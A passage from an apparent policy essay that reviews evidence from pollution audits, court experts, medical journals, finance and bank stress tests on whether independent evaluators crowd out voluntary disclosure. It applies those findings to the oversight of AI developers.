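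- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably less than an honest audit cost.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
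- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

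The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeated readings.

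Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. In its records, readings less than 1.5 times the limit led to a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings over ten times the limit. A plant slightly above the limit therefore risked little if its auditor reported honestly. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they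 had reason to think those readings were genuine.

### What plants submitted

The experiment measures the auditors' honesty and the plants' conduct, but not what plants disclosed voluntarily. The auditors took the readings and wrote the reports, which the law required plants to submit. The experiment also compares two kinds of evaluator, so it can't show how plants would have behaved with none. For AI, it is strong evidence that who chooses, pays and checks an evaluator affects what the evaluator reports, but only indirect evidence about whether evaluators crowd out developers' voluntary disclosure.

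The experiment's closest measure of disclosure is whether plants submitted an audit at all. Around 30% didn't, even though the penalty could be closure and disconnection from water and electricity. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%.

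Neither difference is statistically significant, and both estimates are imprecise. The second year's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of 15. Although honest auditors gave dirty plants more reason to stay away, the data rule out a mass withdrawal, but not a modest change in either direction.

There is weak evidence that the new system led some plants to submit audits when they otherwise would not have. Among plants that submitted audits, the difference in pollution between the two groups is smaller and no longer significant. Duflo and colleagues think this supports the idea that the dirtiest plants under the old system had not submitted theirs. That would be a little odd, because the researchers heard in interviews that a plant could buy an audit report for $200 to $300, so even a very dirty plant could have submitted one cheaply.

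The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, without repeated readings a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side, and without random assignment auditors known for leniency would still win business.

Two further results suggest that checking the auditors mattered. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend partly on accuracy, though that comparison was not randomized. Under the old system, where auditors had not expected any checks, those who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate.

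A government that chooses and pays an AI evaluator has therefore copied only part of the Gujarat reform. It could add the rest by having a second team rerun a random sample of the evaluator's tests. Rechecking should be easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's emissions change between visits, whereas the second team can test the same version of the model. The team would still have to allow for some random variation in the model's answers.

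### A direct test for AI

The most direct experiment would assign an evaluator at random and measure what developers then submit. There are too few frontier developers to give an evaluator to half of them and compare, so a regulator could instead assign the evaluator at random to particular risks in particular models.

Suppose four companies each release five major models a year, and the regulator divides the evidence on each model into six areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and errors in training. This gives 120 combinations of model and area. Before testing begins, the regulator randomly chooses which areas the evaluator will examine and tells each developer. It then compares what developers submit in those areas with what they submit in the others.

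Submissions alone wouldn't show which tests developers chose not to run. Each company would also keep an automatic log of every test it started, including abandoned ones, and the researchers would open it only after the company had submitted. The log might make developers more careful. Both groups would keep logs, so the comparison would still be fair, but the result would apply to developers whose tests are logged.

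Reviewers who didn't know which areas the evaluator had examined would grade the submissions for candour and usefulness. The analysis would have to include areas where the developer submitted nothing. In Gujarat, the researchers surveyed pollution both at plants that had submitted audits and at plants that hadn't, because leaving out the second group could have biased the result.

Developers might also move staff from areas with an evaluator to areas without one. Suppose a company spends ten days testing each of the six areas, and an evaluator takes on three of them. If the company moves four days from each of those three to the others, it spends six days on each area with an evaluator and fourteen on each area without one. The comparison shows a difference of eight days, although each area with an evaluator lost only four and total testing is still sixty days. To detect this, the regulator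 could vary how many areas the evaluator examines from one model to the next, including none and all six, and compare the total days of testing.

The experiment would take years. With 120 combinations split evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of about 26 percentage points or more in, for example, how often developers submit an unfavourable result. After three years, it could detect differences of about 15 points. These figures are optimistic because six areas of the same model are not independent. Regulators in several countries could get an answer sooner by running the same experiment and pooling their results.

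An evaluator with limited staff has to leave some areas unexamined, and a lottery only decides which ones. The regulator could keep the most dangerous areas out of the lottery and have the evaluator examine them every time.

A bigger obstacle is that developers might drop out of the experiment. The Gujarat regulator could impose the new system on plants by letter, whereas the companies in METR's pilot were free to withdraw silently. If companies with bad results dropped out, the comparison would be of very little use, so developers would have to commit before the lottery or be legally required to take part.

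Researchers could run a smaller version without any regulator. They would give several hundred teams of engineers a small AI model with hidden flaws, a budget for testing, and a prize if a panel approved the model. Half the teams, chosen at random, would know that a neutral evaluator was also going to test the model. Because the researchers had planted the flaws and could see every test, they could distinguish teams that never looked for a flaw from teams that found it and did not report it. They could also vary the standard of proof and let some teams respond to the evaluator's report before submitting.

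The effect might be much larger or smaller at a real company. But if prizes and costs were set to make the predicted effect large and the evaluator still didn't change what these teams tested or submitted, there would be much less reason to rely on the models' predictions about crowding out.

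## Courts and medical research

Courts and medical journals have both tried bringing in a neutral expert when an interested party has paid for the evidence. Nobody assigned these experts at random, so it is hard to know what the parties would have done without them.

### Why American judges rarely appoint experts

American federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Cecil and Willging, of the courts' own research body, the Federal Judicial Center, asked all 537 active federal trial judges whether they had ever done so (*Court-Appointed Experts*, 1993). Of the 431 who replied, 86 (20%) had, about half of them only once. Cecil and Willging also interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments.

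Of the judges who answered the question, 87% thought a court-appointed expert could help in some kinds of case. But when Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 described them as an extraordinary step, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned practical problems, with 14 citing the difficulty of finding a neutral expert and 14 the difficulty of paying one. In most civil cases the parties pay the court's expert, so a party may have to pay for testimony that damages its case.

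Judges mostly appointed their own experts when the parties' evidence was already inadequate. Of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment, 13 described a case in which at least one side offered no expert, typically because it couldn't afford one. Others faced two apparently competent experts who contradicted each other on almost everything. The parties' evidence would therefore look worse in trials with a court expert than in trials without one, even if the court's expert had no effect on what the parties did. Comparisons between AI developers could mislead in the same way if evaluators concentrate on companies whose evidence looks weak.

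The appointments also came late. Of the 52 whose timing Cecil and Willging discussed, judges made 21 immediately before or during a trial, and most of the other 31 at about the time the parties finished exchanging evidence. By then, the parties had usually hired their own experts or decided not to, and very few can have expected the court to appoint one. The survey therefore can't show whether neutral experts lead parties to hire fewer of their own.

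One judge routinely appointed experts, in more than twenty cases about asbestos-related disease. Parties in that court could expect a neutral expert only if their own medical experts flatly contradicted each other, so they had little reason to rely on the court's expert instead of their own. A regulator could do something similar by not letting the evaluator start work until the developer has submitted its own tests.

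### What the court's expert changed

When asked whether the outcome was consistent with the advice of the expert they had appointed, 51 of the 58 judges who answered said it was, and only two said it wasn't. However, 21 of the 51 added that the advice had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. Cecil and Willging point out that judges had appointed these experts because the other evidence was missing or evenly balanced, so a credible opinion was bound to carry weight. In laboratory studies they cite, jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than an expert hired by a party.

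Judges therefore seem to behave roughly like the regulator in the crowding-out example, who follows the evaluator's result whenever there is one. But in three cases the judge had doubted testimony from a party's expert and the court's expert confirmed it. In one of them, this allowed the plaintiff to meet the burden of proof. The court's expert made the plaintiff's own expert more valuable in that case, as in the example where the regulator needs two favourable results.

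A court-appointed expert can also help a court obtain evidence that a party has blocked. One judge had to decide whether a planned school for children with multiple disabilities would stand on a seismic fault. Outstanding experts on both sides disagreed bitterly, and the defendants had denied access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to prove their case, but instead reopened the proceedings after the trial and appointed an expert. The expert recommended specific tests, the judge ordered them, and they ruled out the danger.

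The defendants had therefore been blocking evidence that turned out to favour them, which is a reason not to treat every refusal of access as a sign of bad news. The expert's recommendation worked only because the judge could order the tests. An AI evaluator that needs a developer's permission could make the same recommendation and be refused.

The survey contains only limited evidence of how the parties' own experts reacted. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert only once had used the threat of an appointment to encourage a settlement. One judge, who had never appointed an expert, regularly raised the possibility and said that lawyers then either settled or toned down their expert's position. Another warned parties whose experts had taken opposite extremes, and found that this generally changed how the parties evaluated their cases.

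Kim and Yoon's model instead predicts that parties hire more biased experts when the court has its own. The difference may be that a judge can drop the threat to appoint a neutral expert, so lawyers who moderate their claims may avoid the cost and risk of one. A developer gets no such reward if the evaluation will happen anyway. But the evidence that lawyers moderate their claims comes from the recollections of a few judges, who would easily notice a lawyer backing down but might miss one choosing a more partisan expert for the next case.

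### Single joint experts in England

England and Wales went further in April 1999, with reforms designed by the senior judge Lord Woolf. Courts gained the power to make the parties share a "single joint expert". Experts' first duty is now to the court, and their reports must state the substance of the instructions they received. In small injury claims, a separate protocol applies before anyone goes to court. The claimant usually proposes one or more doctors, and a defendant who accepts one of them can't normally use its own expert in the same field.

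Mondaq's *All for one or one for all*, a comment by a law firm, describes how lawyers used to consult an expert and send the report to the other side only if it helped their case. Many solicitors wanted to keep this practice of selective disclosure.

Goriely, Moorhead and Abrams (2002), in *More Civil Justice?*, compared about 150 injury claims that finished before the reforms with about 150 that the same firms opened and closed in the two years afterwards. The number of medical experts per claim fell from 1.24 to 1.01, and the share of claims in which the defendant had its own expert fell from 10% to 4%. Part of these falls may be because only fairly simple claims could start and finish within two years. Small standard claims make a fairer comparison. They averaged only 1.08 experts before the reforms, so there was little duplication to remove, and the number fell to 0.96.

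The rules limited the parties' experts directly, so this fall isn't crowding out in the models' sense. The files are more informative about selective disclosure. A claimant who dislikes an agreed doctor's report can withhold it and go to another doctor, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Carlson v Townsend*. One critic complained that claimants could go down a list of names until they got a report that suited them.

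The files came from claimants' solicitors, so they should include reports that the other side never saw. Only about 3% of claimants had more than one medical expert after the reforms, compared with 13% before. Cherry-picking was evidently rare in small claims, possibly because a second report cost too much or because some solicitors thought they had to share the first one. This is only mildly reassuring about AI developers, because they can rerun an automated test much more cheaply than a claimant can see another doctor.

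Almost everyone Goriely and colleagues interviewed thought that medical reports had become less partisan. The experts with the worst reputations had lost their work because the other side could object to a proposed expert. One solicitor recalled that a consultant might previously have written a favourable report while admitting privately that he didn't believe the client. That became riskier once experts had to state the instructions they had been given.

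In Kim and Yoon's model, the parties can hire anyone they like. The English reforms let one side object to the other's choice of expert, which may explain why they didn't produce the bias the model predicts. A regulator that allowed developers to hire their own auditors could keep a similar right to object.

The same rules made some lawyers less open with their experts. In complex medical negligence cases, solicitors became more careful about the documents they sent to experts, especially clients' statements, and some felt that this restricted the flow of information. These interviews slightly support Redwood Research's worry that an outside team would make a company's staff less candid.

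The reforms also required defendants to explain why they denied liability and to hand over relevant documents. Afterwards, insurers fully admitted liability in 29% of small standard claims, up from 7%. Goriely and colleagues found only 27 workplace claims in which the defendant contested liability or partly blamed the claimant. Solicitors requested documents in 5 of the 15 claims from before the reforms and 11 of the 12 from after. Defendants disclosed at least some documents in 2 of the earlier claims and 5 of the later ones. The sample is tiny, but disclosure seems to have grown because solicitors requested documents more often. Those requests did not involve a neutral expert, so joint experts should not be credited with all the new openness.

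### Did joint experts replace the parties' own?

The UK Register of Expert Witnesses has surveyed its members every two years about the reports they write. Pamplin (2011), in *Expert analysis*, gives the averages:

| Reports per expert per year | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For one party, under the court's rules | 48 | 41 | 45 | 54 | 54 | 57 | 56 |
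| As single joint expert | – | 12 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 9 |
| Private advice to one party | 19 | 21 | 11 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 15 |

The number of reports written for one party dipped after the reforms but had passed its earlier level by 2005. On these figures, joint reports added to the parties' own evidence and replaced little of it. There is also no sign of a lasting shift to private advisers, who don't have to follow the court's rules and can be as partisan as the client wants.

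However, the total number of reports could have fallen despite these averages. If the most partisan experts left the market, those who remained may have taken over their work and each written more reports, even if the parties commissioned fewer overall. The experts also chose whether to answer the survey.

The parties kept their own experts where the most money was at stake. Joint experts became the norm in lower-value claims, according to the Law Society Gazette. But the Gazette's *Could experts appointed by the court help to speed up catastrophic injury claims?* reports that in the largest injury cases, often worth millions, it is not unusual for the claimant to have ten or more experts and the defendant six. Approval of a frontier AI system would be worth far more than any injury claim, so developers could easily afford to keep running their own tests alongside an evaluator's.

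English courts also let a party answer a neutral expert with evidence of its own. In *Daniels v Walker*, as the Law Society Gazette's *Personal injury law* explains, Lord Woolf allowed a defendant who was dissatisfied with a joint expert's report to obtain his own, and treated the joint expert as a first step. This resembles the arrangement in which a developer sees the evaluator's report before deciding whether to run its own tests. The party pays for more evidence only when it dislikes the neutral expert's report, which may be because it thinks the expert made a mistake or because the expert was right and the answer was unwelcome.

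Joint work has since declined, from about 15 joint instructions per expert in 2009 to about five a year by 2017, according to the New Law Journal's *The expert's view* (2017). One reason may be a 2011 Supreme Court ruling that clients can sue their expert witnesses. A joint expert works for every party in the case, and at least one is likely to be disappointed. The New Law Journal's *Demise of the single joint expert?* (2013) reports that experts were wary of joint work for this reason. AI evaluators might also be reluctant to take difficult cases if developers could sue them over a bad report, so governments would do well to give evaluators legal protection.

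### A medical journal that required outside analysis

In July 2005, *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, began requiring that academic statisticians independently analyse industry-sponsored trials. The rule followed a series of scandals in which drug makers had hidden, omitted or manipulated unfavourable data, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013). No other major journal adopted the rule, which created a natural experiment.

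There were rumours that drug companies would boycott *JAMA*. To see whether they had, Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis*, classified every randomized trial that *JAMA* published in the three years before the rule and the three years after it. They did the same for two competitors, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) and *The Lancet*. In this table, the first number in each pair is for the earlier period:

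| Trials published | *JAMA* | *NEJM* | *The Lancet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry funding or support | 107 → 63 | 155 → 196 | 106 → 129 |
| – industry was the only funder | 49 → 39 | 82 → 102 | 47 → 79 |
| – industry was one of several funders | 23 → 5 | 47 → 50 | 29 → 32 |
| – industry only supplied drugs or equipment | 35 → 19 | 26 → 44 | 30 → 18 |
| All other trials | 71 → 70 | 103 → 80 | 93 → 81 |

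*JAMA* published 44 fewer industry trials after the rule, a drop of about two in five, while its number of other trials hardly changed, so a general loss of interest in publishing trials there can't explain the drop. The pattern also held when Wager and colleagues excluded the first six months, when the journal may still have been publishing papers it had received before the rule.

The published papers can't show whether companies submitted fewer trials or *JAMA* rejected more of them. Wager and colleagues asked the journal for acceptance rates by funding source, but these were not available. Total submissions rose from 4,615 in 2002 to 5,744 in 2005, fell to 5,354 in 2006, and were still below the 2005 level in 2008. Wager and colleagues regard this as consistent with a drop in industry submissions. But the total covers every kind of paper and changes by hundreds, while *JAMA* was publishing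 only about 15 fewer industry trials a year, so the total is a poor guide to how many trials companies submitted.

The competitors could also have changed their policies and begun to accept more industry trials. And they aren't an ideal comparison group, because a trial that moved from *JAMA* to *The Lancet* lowers one count and raises the other, which makes the rule's effect look larger. Together the three journals published 368 industry trials before the rule and 388 after it. Wager and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies sent their trials elsewhere. If so, the rule reduced the number of industry trials submitted to *JAMA* but not the number published across the three journals.

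### The wrong trials disappeared

The number of trials in *JAMA* that industry funded alone fell by only 20%, compared with 46% for trials to which it only supplied materials and 78% for jointly funded trials. If companies were avoiding outside analysis, the largest fall should have been in trials they funded alone. Academic statisticians usually analyse the other two kinds already, so the rule would have changed little for those trials.

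Part of this is due to wider trends. Trials funded only by industry grew by 40% in the other two journals, so *JAMA* might have published about 69 of them without the rule. It published 39, a shortfall of 43%. The same calculation gives shortfalls of 51% for trials with donated materials and 80% for jointly funded trials. The pattern is therefore less extreme than it first looks, but the shortfall is still largest for jointly funded trials, whose sponsors should have had the least reason to avoid the rule.

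Companies may have boycotted *JAMA* in protest, using their influence to keep jointly funded trials out of the journal as well as their own. Academic researchers may also have avoided it because they were unsure whether the rule applied to them. The cause may instead have been unrelated to the rule, such as a change in what the editors wanted to publish. There were only 23 jointly funded trials in the earlier period, so chance could also have exaggerated the fall. An AI regulator could at least avoid confusion about who is covered by stating exactly which submissions an evaluator will check.

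### Why *JAMA* gave up the rule

*JAMA* dropped the requirement in June 2013. Its editor, Howard Bauchner, wrote that some people in universities and industry saw it as a barrier to publishing important trials. In a passage quoted by Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013), he added that over the previous two years the extra analyses had generally not led to meaningful changes in the results. He also thought that reporting standards had improved and trial data had become more transparent.

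Critics had doubted the rule from the start. *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies* (2006), a letter to a rival journal, argued that academics have their own biases and usually escape the intense scrutiny that drug regulators apply to companies. On that view, outside analysis was a second check on numbers that regulators would examine anyway.

Bauchner's observation about unchanged results is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. Suppose that 20 of 100 industry trials contain an error that an outside statistician would correct, and that companies send 15 of these and 25 of the sound trials to other journals. The statisticians would then find errors in only 5 of the remaining 60 trials, or 8%. The rule would look almost useless, although it had kept most of the faulty trials out of the journal. Companies might also have corrected errors before an outsider could find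 them. The observation would fit equally well if there were few errors in the first place, and nobody appears to have compared the trials that stayed with those that left.

Bauchner still supported independent analysis. Earlier in 2013, as The BMJ noted, he had called for academics who did not work for the sponsor to analyse company trials. He seems to have decided that a single journal couldn't insist on it.

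His predecessor had seen the same problem. In 2010, according to Neale (2010), *JAMA*'s two top editors urged other journals to adopt the requirement together. A shared rule would have left companies with far less choice of where to publish. But each competing journal could expect to receive good trials that the requirement had driven away from *JAMA*, so it had little to gain by joining.

### Somewhere else to go

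A company's decision to avoid an evaluator depends heavily on what it loses by going elsewhere. Suppose that publication in *JAMA* is worth 100 to a drug company, but the delay and awkward questions of an outside analysis reduce that to 95. If publication in another leading journal is worth 97, the company chooses the other journal. If its best alternative were worth only 60, it would readily accept the analysis. The large fall at *JAMA* may therefore reflect a mild dislike of scrutiny combined with two very close substitutes.

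People in a lawsuit can't usually move to a court with easier rules, but they can settle to avoid disclosure. Goriely and colleagues heard that some landlords tried to settle tenants' claims immediately rather than risk disclosing the whole housing file. The tenant may be satisfied, but other tenants with the same problem never see the evidence.

AI developers have some alternatives too. They can release a system first in a country that requires less evidence or, where testing is voluntary, choose a different evaluator or none. If submissions to a strict evaluator fell, a researcher would need to check what developers gave to everyone else before concluding that they had stopped producing evidence.

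Companies have fewer ways to avoid outside scrutiny when public bodies appraise their drugs. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which drugs to pay for. The company submits its trials and an economic model, and NICE commissions an academic group to check them. In Germany, the company submits a dossier on a new drug, and the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) usually assesses it. A committee representing doctors, hospitals and insurers then decides whether the drug is better than existing treatments.

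Neither system gives the benefit of the doubt to a company that doesn't provide evidence. If the company submits nothing to NICE, the appraisal ends without a recommendation. If its German dossier is missing or incomplete, the law treats any added benefit as unproven. The litigation models also support this rule.

Companies sometimes decline to submit evidence to NICE, but not every such case is crowding out. NICE assesses whether a drug is worth its price, so a company with excellent trials and a very high price may expect a refusal and not submit. In Germany, the committee's verdict is used in price negotiations, after which a company can take its drug off the market. A company that does so might have done the same if insurers had offered a low price without any independent assessment.

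A company's earlier submissions to the body that licenses medicines can help to separate these motives, because licensing involves close scrutiny of the trials but does not depend on price. A company that has submitted its trials for a licence and then avoids NICE is probably not trying to hide them, though it may still want to avoid questions about its economic model or about how the drug compares with a rival. If a company withdraws after price negotiations, it has already seen both the assessment and the offer, so its withdrawal is weak evidence of its attitude to scrutiny.

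Differences between the company's estimates and the assessors' also don't show how the prospect of being checked affects the company's candor. If the company says that a drug offers good value and the academic group finds that it doesn't, the check has been useful, but the company might have submitted a more or less candid analysis if it had expected no check. Finding out would require a comparison with similar submissions made without an assessor.

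An AI safety regulator doesn't negotiate prices, so a developer's failure to submit evidence should be easier to interpret. Market size would still matter, because a developer might work hard to satisfy the US or the EU but skip a small country with the same requirements if sales there wouldn't cover the cost of the delay.

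## Finance, pollution control and aviation

Every drug company faces the same assessors, so researchers have no unassessed companies whose submissions they could use for comparison. In finance, some companies lose outside scrutiny while similar ones keep it, and researchers can measure how much each group then discloses.

### When an analyst leaves

A financial analyst at a brokerage firm studies a company and publishes forecasts of its profits. Many companies also publish their own forecasts, which the law doesn't require. If analysts' forecasts lead companies to publish fewer of their own, a company that loses an analyst should publish more.

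Testing this is difficult because analysts choose which companies to follow. An analyst may drop a company because its business has changed, and the same change could affect what the company discloses. Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Shaping Liquidity* by studying 43 brokerage firms that closed their research departments between 2000 and 2008, when research had stopped paying for itself. The companies these firms had followed lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Balakrishnan and colleagues matched about 2,100 of these losses with similar companies that had not lost an analyst in this way. All the companies in the main comparison had previously published forecasts.

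In the quarter before they lost an analyst, 27.5% of the companies issued a forecast. The loss raised that share by 4.9 percentage points relative to the matched companies, and most of the increase lasted for a year. There was no sign of a change before the analyst left, although one would probably have appeared by then if something else were driving both the loss and the increase.

The extra forecasts were mostly bad news. Companies became 2.9 percentage points more likely to publish a forecast below analysts' expectations, up from about 18%, but no more likely to publish one above them. This fits the disclosure models well. In the earlier example, an evaluator that finds half of what developers hold raises the disclosure threshold from 0.414 to 0.449. If it leaves, the developers that start disclosing again have results between those two figures, below the average of 0.5. An evaluator may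 therefore crowd out mildly bad news in particular.

The response also depended on which analyst left:

| Analyst who left | Rise in share of companies issuing a forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Served private investors | 6.1 |
| Served only large institutions | 1.2 |
| Highly rated | 13.3 |
| Not highly rated | 3.1 |
| Research mostly about the company itself | 5.6 |
| Research mostly about its industry | 2.5 |

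Large institutions can do a lost analyst's work themselves, which may be why companies hardly reacted when only institutions were affected. Companies that habitually met or beat analysts' forecasts also reacted less. Balakrishnan and colleagues had expected this, because earlier research suggests that companies that manipulate their reported profits prefer less attention. Similarly, an AI developer with something to hide might welcome the loss of an evaluator and not disclose more to make up for it.

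Companies that had never published forecasts rarely started after losing an analyst. Only 27 of 769 such losses led to a forecast in the next quarter. Starting is a big step because investors then expect the company to continue, and its share price tends to fall if it stops. An evaluator can't crowd out disclosure that a company wasn't going to make, so the risk of crowding out is greatest at the companies that disclose most.

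The forecasts seem to have replaced much of the information investors lost. When an analyst left, the company's shares became harder to trade without moving the price, which usually means that some investors know more than others. A quarter later, the shares of companies that published forecasts were nearly as easy to trade as before, but those of the other companies had not recovered. If this also works in reverse, an evaluator adds less than its reports would suggest when a company already discloses a lot.

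The main threat to this study is that brokerage firms sometimes closed their share-trading business along with their research. That happened in only about one case in eight, and companies that lost a trading firm but no analyst didn't change their forecasts. The remaining analysts' work also became more biased after a closure, so companies may have been responding to worse outside information as well as less of it. The study is still the best evidence in finance that companies treat outside scrutiny as a substitute for their own disclosure.

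### When an analyst arrives

Governments are adding AI evaluators, so it would be more useful to know what companies do when they gain an analyst than when they lose one. Anantharaman and Zhang (2008), in *Cover Me*, studied both gains and losses, using 9,307 yearly observations of American companies from 1997 to 2006. They compared each change in the number of analysts with the change in the company's own forecasts and similar guidance over the following year.

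Companies published significantly more after losing analysts, but did not publish less after gaining them. Taken at face value, the second result suggests that adding an evaluator would not reduce what developers disclose. One possible reason for the difference is that a company can easily add a forecast but attracts suspicion if it drops one. Similarly, a developer that has published a certain test with every model would find it awkward to leave the test out of the next system card. An evaluator might then have little effect on existing kinds of disclosure but discourage new ones, and the missing new disclosures would be much harder to notice.

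However, the study could not have detected the most extreme kind of crowding out, in which a company gains analysts and stops publishing guidance altogether. The database of company guidance was incomplete, so Anantharaman and Zhang included only companies that appeared in it both before and after the change.

Here too, analysts chose which companies to follow. Anantharaman and Zhang controlled for sales growth, financial losses, mergers and other likely reasons for those choices. They also point out that most things that drive analysts away, such as poor results, tend to reduce a company's guidance, so they can't easily explain an increase. The published version of *Cover Me* strengthens the case by showing that companies responded particularly when they lost analysts because brokerage firms shrank. It too finds no response to gaining analysts.

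The two studies disagree about why companies respond. Anantharaman and Zhang think managers mainly want to attract analysts back, because the response appeared only after October 2000, when a new rule stopped American companies from giving analysts information privately. Managers who only wanted to inform investors would have published more before the rule as well. Balakrishnan and colleagues think managers are replacing information that private investors lost, and they find no increase in the number of analysts in the quarter after a company loses coverage.

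If Anantharaman and Zhang are right, an evaluator that developers want to attract could encourage disclosure, and the evidence for crowding out is weaker than it looks. Their result also shows that counting public documents can miss private disclosure. Before the rule, companies may have responded to the loss of an analyst with phone calls that no database recorded. AI developers can still talk to evaluators in private, so a change in what they publish may not match the change in what they reveal overall.

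### Banks after the European stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a severe downturn. In the European tests of 2010 and 2011, banks ran the calculations using the supervisors' assumptions. At the time, investors were worried that Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain might not repay their debts, so the authorities also had details of each bank's lending to governments made public. Before the tests, only about 4% of the European institutions in one sample reported their exposure to all five countries.

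In their 2012 draft, *Mandatory supervisory disclosure, voluntary disclosure, and risk-taking of financial institutions*, Bischof and Daske examined whether banks went on publishing these details in their own reports. They compared 82 banks that took part in the tests or a related exercise with 104 other banks and 87 insurers. They read 2,012 sets of reports from 2009 to 2011 and recorded when each institution first disclosed each kind of detail. The next table shows how the share of institutions disclosing each kind changed in the first reports after the relevant test.

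| Detail disclosed | Tested banks (percentage points) | Other institutions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to governments, by country (2010 test) | +16.2 | +1.5 |
| How the bank valued those loans in its accounts (2011 test) | +48.5 | +12.0 |
| When those loans fell due (2011 test) | +34.4 | +10.5 |
| Other lending, by country (2011 test) | +14.1 | −0.4 |

This looks like crowding in. However, supervisors did not choose the banks at random. They chose large ones, which were under the most pressure from investors during the debt crisis and might have disclosed more without a test. The best evidence against this explanation is that tested banks tended to start reporting a given detail just after the test that had published it, and general pressure from investors is unlikely to have followed the same schedule. The result for the 2010 test is less certain. In the next set of reports,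 the share disclosing rose by another 15 points among tested banks and 5 points among the others, so the tested banks' faster increase was not specific to the period just after the test. The difference is also no longer statistically significant in one of Bischof and Daske's models once they control for other factors.

Regulators could also have pressed the banks to disclose. Italy's securities regulator publicly called for more disclosure in August 2011, and ten Italian institutions first disclosed in their next reports. Excluding those ten doesn't change the results. Bischof and Daske found no similar clusters in other countries, but they can't rule out private pressure on individual banks.

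The tests did not end selective disclosure. Tested banks started reporting their lending to the five countries sooner if that lending was smaller or had fallen. The paper's 2013 version, *Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity*, adds that the gap between buying and selling prices for tested banks' shares widened after the 2011 test, but the increase came entirely from banks that did not keep up the disclosures. Investors may have been penalizing those banks for not disclosing, although the banks could also have been in worse financial shape.

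The supervisors made banks compile the information rather than discovering it independently, and the banks then kept publishing it. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an evaluator that required every developer to fill in the same form, for example about which scoring programs had access to a model's reasoning, and published the answers once. Developers would already have built the records needed to answer it, so they might then update the form with each new model.

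Even if banks disclose more after a stress test, outsiders may investigate them less. Heitz and Wheeler find that bank share prices moved more closely with the whole market after American stress-test results came out, a sign that the prices contained less information about individual banks. Supervisors use those prices, so Heitz and Wheeler suggest that publishing the results could leave supervisors knowing less. An official AI evaluator might similarly discourage academics and journalists from examining the models it evaluates.

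### German companies whose competitors must publish

A company's disclosure can also fall when outsiders learn more about its competitors. German law has required companies with limited liability to publish their accounts since the 1980s, but at first hardly anyone enforced it, and only 5% to 10% complied. A 2007 reform introduced central enforcement and escalating fines, and compliance rose above 90%. Businesses whose owners are personally liable for their debts remained exempt.

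*When you talk, I remain silent* (Breuer, Hombach and Müller, 2021) studies how this reform affected the exempt businesses, using confidential data from Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, which collects accounts to judge whether companies can pay their bills. After the reform, the share of limited-liability companies whose accounts the bureau held rose by 68%, while the share of exempt businesses whose accounts it held fell by 43%. The two shares had moved similarly before the reform, and the fall began when the newly enforced accounts became public. Because over half of the companies in the bureau's data were exempt, the fall could have offset much of the gain.

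These figures can't show whether exempt businesses refused to hand over their accounts or the bureau stopped asking for them. The bureau estimates missing data from similar companies in the same industry, so it had less need to ask once it had more accounts to work from. Similarly, a regulator that receives an evaluator's report on every AI model may send developers fewer questions, and their submissions would then shrink even if they remained willing to disclose.

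Breuer and colleagues therefore also looked at what companies published themselves. Limited-liability companies above a certain size must publish audited accounts and a management report, while those just below it need only publish a brief, unaudited balance sheet. To estimate what companies near the size limit would publish voluntarily, Breuer and colleagues used much larger companies, which they expected to publish more than the law required anyway. These published about 365 characters per online view of their accounts, so the predicted amount for a company with 22 views is about 8,000 characters. Companies just above the size limit published 65% more than this method predicted, and those just below it published 35% less.

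This estimate assumes that small companies want to publish as much per reader as large ones, which is questionable. Another comparison does not rely on that assumption. The difference between companies on either side of the limit was larger where more regulated companies operated in the same industry and district, and in industries where companies tended to grow and shrink together. These are the conditions under which a company's competitors reveal the most about it.

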